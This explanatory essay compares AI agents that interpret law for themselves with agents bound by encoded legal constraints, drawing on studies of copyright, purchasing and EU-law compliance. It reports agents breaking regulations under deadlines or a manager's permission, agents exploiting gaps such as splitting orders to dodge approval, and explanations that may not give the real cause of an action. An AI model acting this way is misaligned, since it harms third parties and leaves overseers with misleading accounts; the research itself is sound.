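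When told not to worry about licences, all seven proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted pictures than on the plain request, while all four open-weight models chose more. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences at all may have prompted the proprietary models to comply with them.

In about 45 of 100 violations examined from three of the models, the agent never opened the copyright information. In about 25, it opened the information but then lost track of which pictures were restricted or assumed that the user had already cleared the rights to everything in the folder. It knowingly put the user's wishes ahead of the law in only about 10. Most of these failures therefore had little to do with interpreting copyright law, and an agent that can explain a statute may still not notice that it applies.

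The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, in which small fines made some models less compliant, also tested other pressures. Across different wordings and fines, the 12 models complied in 43.5 to 89.5 percent of trials. Many complied less often when the instructions said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering large purchases. The sentence quoted in the paper doesn't state what buyers must do, so some models may have failed to comply because the duty was unclear rather than because they disregarded it.

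A deadline had the largest effect. The certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver, while the others took two or three, so an urgent request put pressure on the agent to choose an uncertified one. With that softer wording, a small fine and an urgent request, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. When an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked was added, Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100 percent compliance, but no other model exceeded 45 percent. Real companies also have deadlines, and environmental regulations still apply when a delivery would be late.

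A manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent when it was told in its instructions that another company had been fined. After a neutral request to double-check, most models kept their lawful choices and often corrected unlawful ones.

Agents also did poorly with European law. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes ten scenarios, each based on a provision of the EU's AI Act or the GDPR, in which an agent was told to do something illegal. Eighteen models refused between 14 and 56 percent of the time. Critics objected that nobody had told the agents to follow EU law. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it also illustrates how much compliance depends on someone specifying the jurisdiction.

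Models' self-reports are quite different. Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt adapted psychologist Tom Tyler's well-known survey on why people obey the law and gave it to nine models in three studies, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026). When the models answered as if they were human, their attitudes were broadly similar to those of Tyler's average respondent but differed sharply on whether people have an obligation to obey the law. Giving the models a race or gender changed their answers substantially and sometimes reproduced stereotypes. When the questions were about tasks AI models might carry out themselves, all nine reported near-complete compliance. Some models' answers expressed a strong sense of obligation, and others a more neutral attitude.

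Unlike the purchasing and copyright experiments, which measured conduct, the survey measured answers to questions, so it is poor evidence of what a model will do at work. The studies also used different models, and newer ones may behave better.

None of these studies gives the same agents the same norm in both encoded and unencoded form. The purchasing and copyright experiments also used norms that are unusually easy to encode. A few lines of code could reject any large order from an uncertified supplier, or hide every picture with a commercial copyright notice. The results are therefore good evidence that agents under pressure don't reliably follow clear rules given in words, but little evidence about standards like reasonable care or good faith, which would also be hard to encode.

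### Comparing the two approaches

An agent that reads the law for itself has its clearest advantage where the law is vague or nobody has encoded it. It can apply a standard such as "drive reasonably" to facts that no programmer anticipated. Its answer may still be wrong, and in cases of open texture there may be no right answer yet, but a constraint function for the same standard would usually cover only a few obvious violations.

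Encoded law is predictable because a function returns the same number whenever it receives the same facts. A company can test it before use, and a customer can find out in advance what it will do. In the purchasing experiment, one sentence about a deadline changed what almost every model did. Kolt and colleagues worry that language models, whose output varies from run to run, could make important decisions more arbitrary and so undermine the rule of law. But an encoding can also repeat the same error. The benefits systems that miscalculated debts did so consistently, which increased the number of victims.

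**Auditing.** An auditor can rerun an encoded norm's function on the recorded facts and see which condition produced the result. For a law-reading agent, the auditor has a written explanation. In the purchasing experiment, 96 percent of 6,743 violations came with an explanation that at least mentioned the regulation, so a person who read the explanations would have caught most violations. The share that didn't mention it ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 percent by model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares. Okamoto and colleagues recommend hard-coded checks for models whose explanations are a weak guide to violations.

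An agent's explanation can reveal a doubtful reading of the law, such as the assumption that a user owns the rights to everything in a folder. A function that contains the same assumption returns only 0, so an auditor would have to compare the code with the statute to find the assumption. But the explanation may not give the real cause of what the agent did.

When a legislature amends a statute, someone has to find and rewrite every function that depends on it, and perhaps retrain the agent. An agent that reads the law itself can look up the new text on the day it takes effect. Kolt and his co-authors consider this a major advantage because existing institutions "automatically" keep the target of alignment up to date.

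Letting an agent read the law for itself is a risk when the law changes, because its behaviour could change overnight in thousands of places, possibly before anyone has tested it under the new law. The agent also has to find the current version, and a model trained on years of old judgments may rely on one that a court has since overturned. Encoding the change is slower, but the delay gives lawyers time to review it and run test cases.

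**Loopholes.** An agent trained to minimise a penalty will exploit any gap between the penalty function and the law, for example by splitting a purchase into two orders to stay below an approval threshold. An agent that reads the law can consider the purpose of the approval rule and treat the two orders as one. Kolt and his co-authors go further and want agents to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than a set of penalties to avoid, an attitude Hart called the "internal point of view".

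But the same abilities that let an agent see the purpose of a rule also let it construct excuses for making an exception. Kolt and his co-authors warn of "legal zero-days", which are previously undiscovered weaknesses in the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors raise the related problem of telling whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or just defending what it wanted to do. A fixed function can't be persuaded by argument, although someone can feed it false facts.

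The better approach depends on the law and on how capable the agent is. An encoding is better where the rule is clear and violations are easy to detect, and reading is better where applying the law depends on its purpose or the circumstances. As models improve, they should miss fewer legal questions and misread fewer statutes, but that doesn't settle who had the authority to choose their interpretation.

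### Who has authority over the encoding?

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". His remark, which was about programming in general, is almost literally true of someone who encodes a statute. A police officer who ignores drivers going 5 mph over the limit decides one driver at a time and can be overruled by a superior, whereas a programmer who puts the same tolerance into a speed function decides for every van in the fleet.

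Choosing a weight goes further than choosing a tolerance, which is arguably an interpretation of how people apply the law. A weight determines how much extra profit justifies breaking the law, and no legislature has voted on that. The firm that chooses the weight also often gains from a lower one.

Firms have similar power over agents that read the law, but it is less visible. They choose the model, its training and its standing instructions. An agent told to follow the literal text will make different decisions from one told to follow the law's purpose, and perhaps nobody outside the firm will know which instruction it received. Having agents read the law for themselves therefore doesn't return these choices to legislatures and courts.

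One answer is for the state to publish official encodings, as the "Rules as Code" programmes could eventually do. Every company would then use the same tolerance for speeding, and voters could blame the government for it. But one mistake in an official encoding would affect every agent in the country. The law would also have to specify what happens when the statute and the official code conflict. If the statute prevails, a company that followed the code could still be liable. If the code prevails, it becomes the law, with the drawbacks for courts and citizens that Jespersen and colleagues described.

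An official encoding would probably also leave out the weights, because a government that published a strictness weight for speeding would be announcing how much money justifies breaking its own speed limit. It could more comfortably publish hard constraints, a priority ordering or a limit on risk, which still involve political choices but don't put a price on each offence.

If officials have language models draft the official code, AI systems would help write the rules that bind AI systems. Kolt and his co-authors worry about this kind of circularity in lawmaking generally, and suggest restricting AI's role and keeping consequential legal decisions with humans.

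Companies could instead publish what they use. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see the specifications and standing instructions of systems in use, with trade secrets removed where necessary, as well as design decisions such as the choice of jurisdiction. For an encoded agent, this would include the constraint functions, weights and rankings.

A list of weights would mean little without the units and scale of the task score, so it would be more useful to publish the resulting trade-offs, such as "this van will exceed the limit by 2 mph if that saves more than ten minutes". The drawback of publication is that people learn where the gaps are, such as the size below which an order needs no approval.

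The third answer is to let people challenge an encoding in court. A parent could argue that a van's definition of "stop" doesn't match the school-bus law, and a judge could order the company to change it. Courts are good at this kind of question but less suited to deciding whether a weight should be 3 or 4. A court might well reject both weights, because the statute doesn't permit anyone to break it when other goals outweigh it.

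Appeals are also slow, and the agent may repeat the disputed act thousands of times before a ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge's ruling could change how all law-following agents interpret a law, which would magnify that judge's unusual legal philosophy or honest mistake. They propose that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the United States, hear such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. A panel is less likely to rule eccentrically, but it takes up more judges' time, and its mistakes would spread just as widely.

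### Designs that combine the two

A designer can encode clear limits and have a language model interpret the rest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Each agent also has "smart legal instruments", machine-readable documents that the system evaluates while the agent works. These can contain deterministic clauses, which suit exact conditions such as a spending limit. The system also provides for "semantic evaluation", which deals with meaning.

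An instrument can also include a clause that brings in the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at the time of each act, which in principle combines fixed limits with law that stays current. Blycha and colleagues also want a "legal kill switch" to revoke an agent's authority. They involve a registry and legal documents because a company's own runtime checks can control what an agent has access to, but don't establish under whose authority it acts. The paper lists drafting and participants outside the framework among the design's limits, and empirical validation among its open questions. It is therefore not yet known how often the two kinds of check would disagree, or how well the system would handle disagreements.

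The simplest way to resolve a disagreement is to let either check block an action. Suppose an encoded gate misses 10 percent of violations and a language model misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2 percent of violations get past both. But using both checks also blocks more lawful actions. If each wrongly blocks 5 percent of them, the two together block almost 10 percent.

The 2 percent figure is optimistic because the checks often rely on the same facts. If a remote assistant wrongly reports that a school bus has no active signals, the gate and the language model will both conclude that the van may pass. An independent source of information, such as a second camera, would reduce this risk more than a second check based on the same report.

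A designer could also let the language model lift an encoded limit when it finds an exception. This would help the van that needs to cross a red light to make way for an ambulance. But it would also expose every limit to the kind of persuasion that worked in the purchasing experiment, where a deadline was enough to make most agents ignore a regulation. For a serious limit, it's safer to encode the known exceptions and let the model add restrictions but not remove them. A person can approve other exceptions if there is time to ask.

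For the picture-choosing agent, the gate could hide every picture with a commercial copyright notice, whatever the user wanted. This would prevent agents from choosing those pictures, whether they had never looked for the notice or had seen it and ignored it. The language model would handle licences with unusual terms and pictures with no notice. When Hui and colleagues removed the copyright information, many models chose copyrighted pictures more often, so an agent that finds no notice should ask the user or choose another picture. The gate would also hide pictures the client had bought a licence for, unless someone gave it a list of those licences.

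Designers can also have a language model draft a constraint function from a new statute, have lawyers correct and approve it, and let the agent run only the approved version. Kolt and his co-authors mention that AI systems could search existing law for loopholes so that people can close them. The same kind of search could test a draft encoding before any agent uses it. Drafting and reviewing encodings this way keeps most of the predictability of code and shortens the delay in updating it after the law changes, but it can't help with a standard that depends on facts nobody will know until the agent acts.
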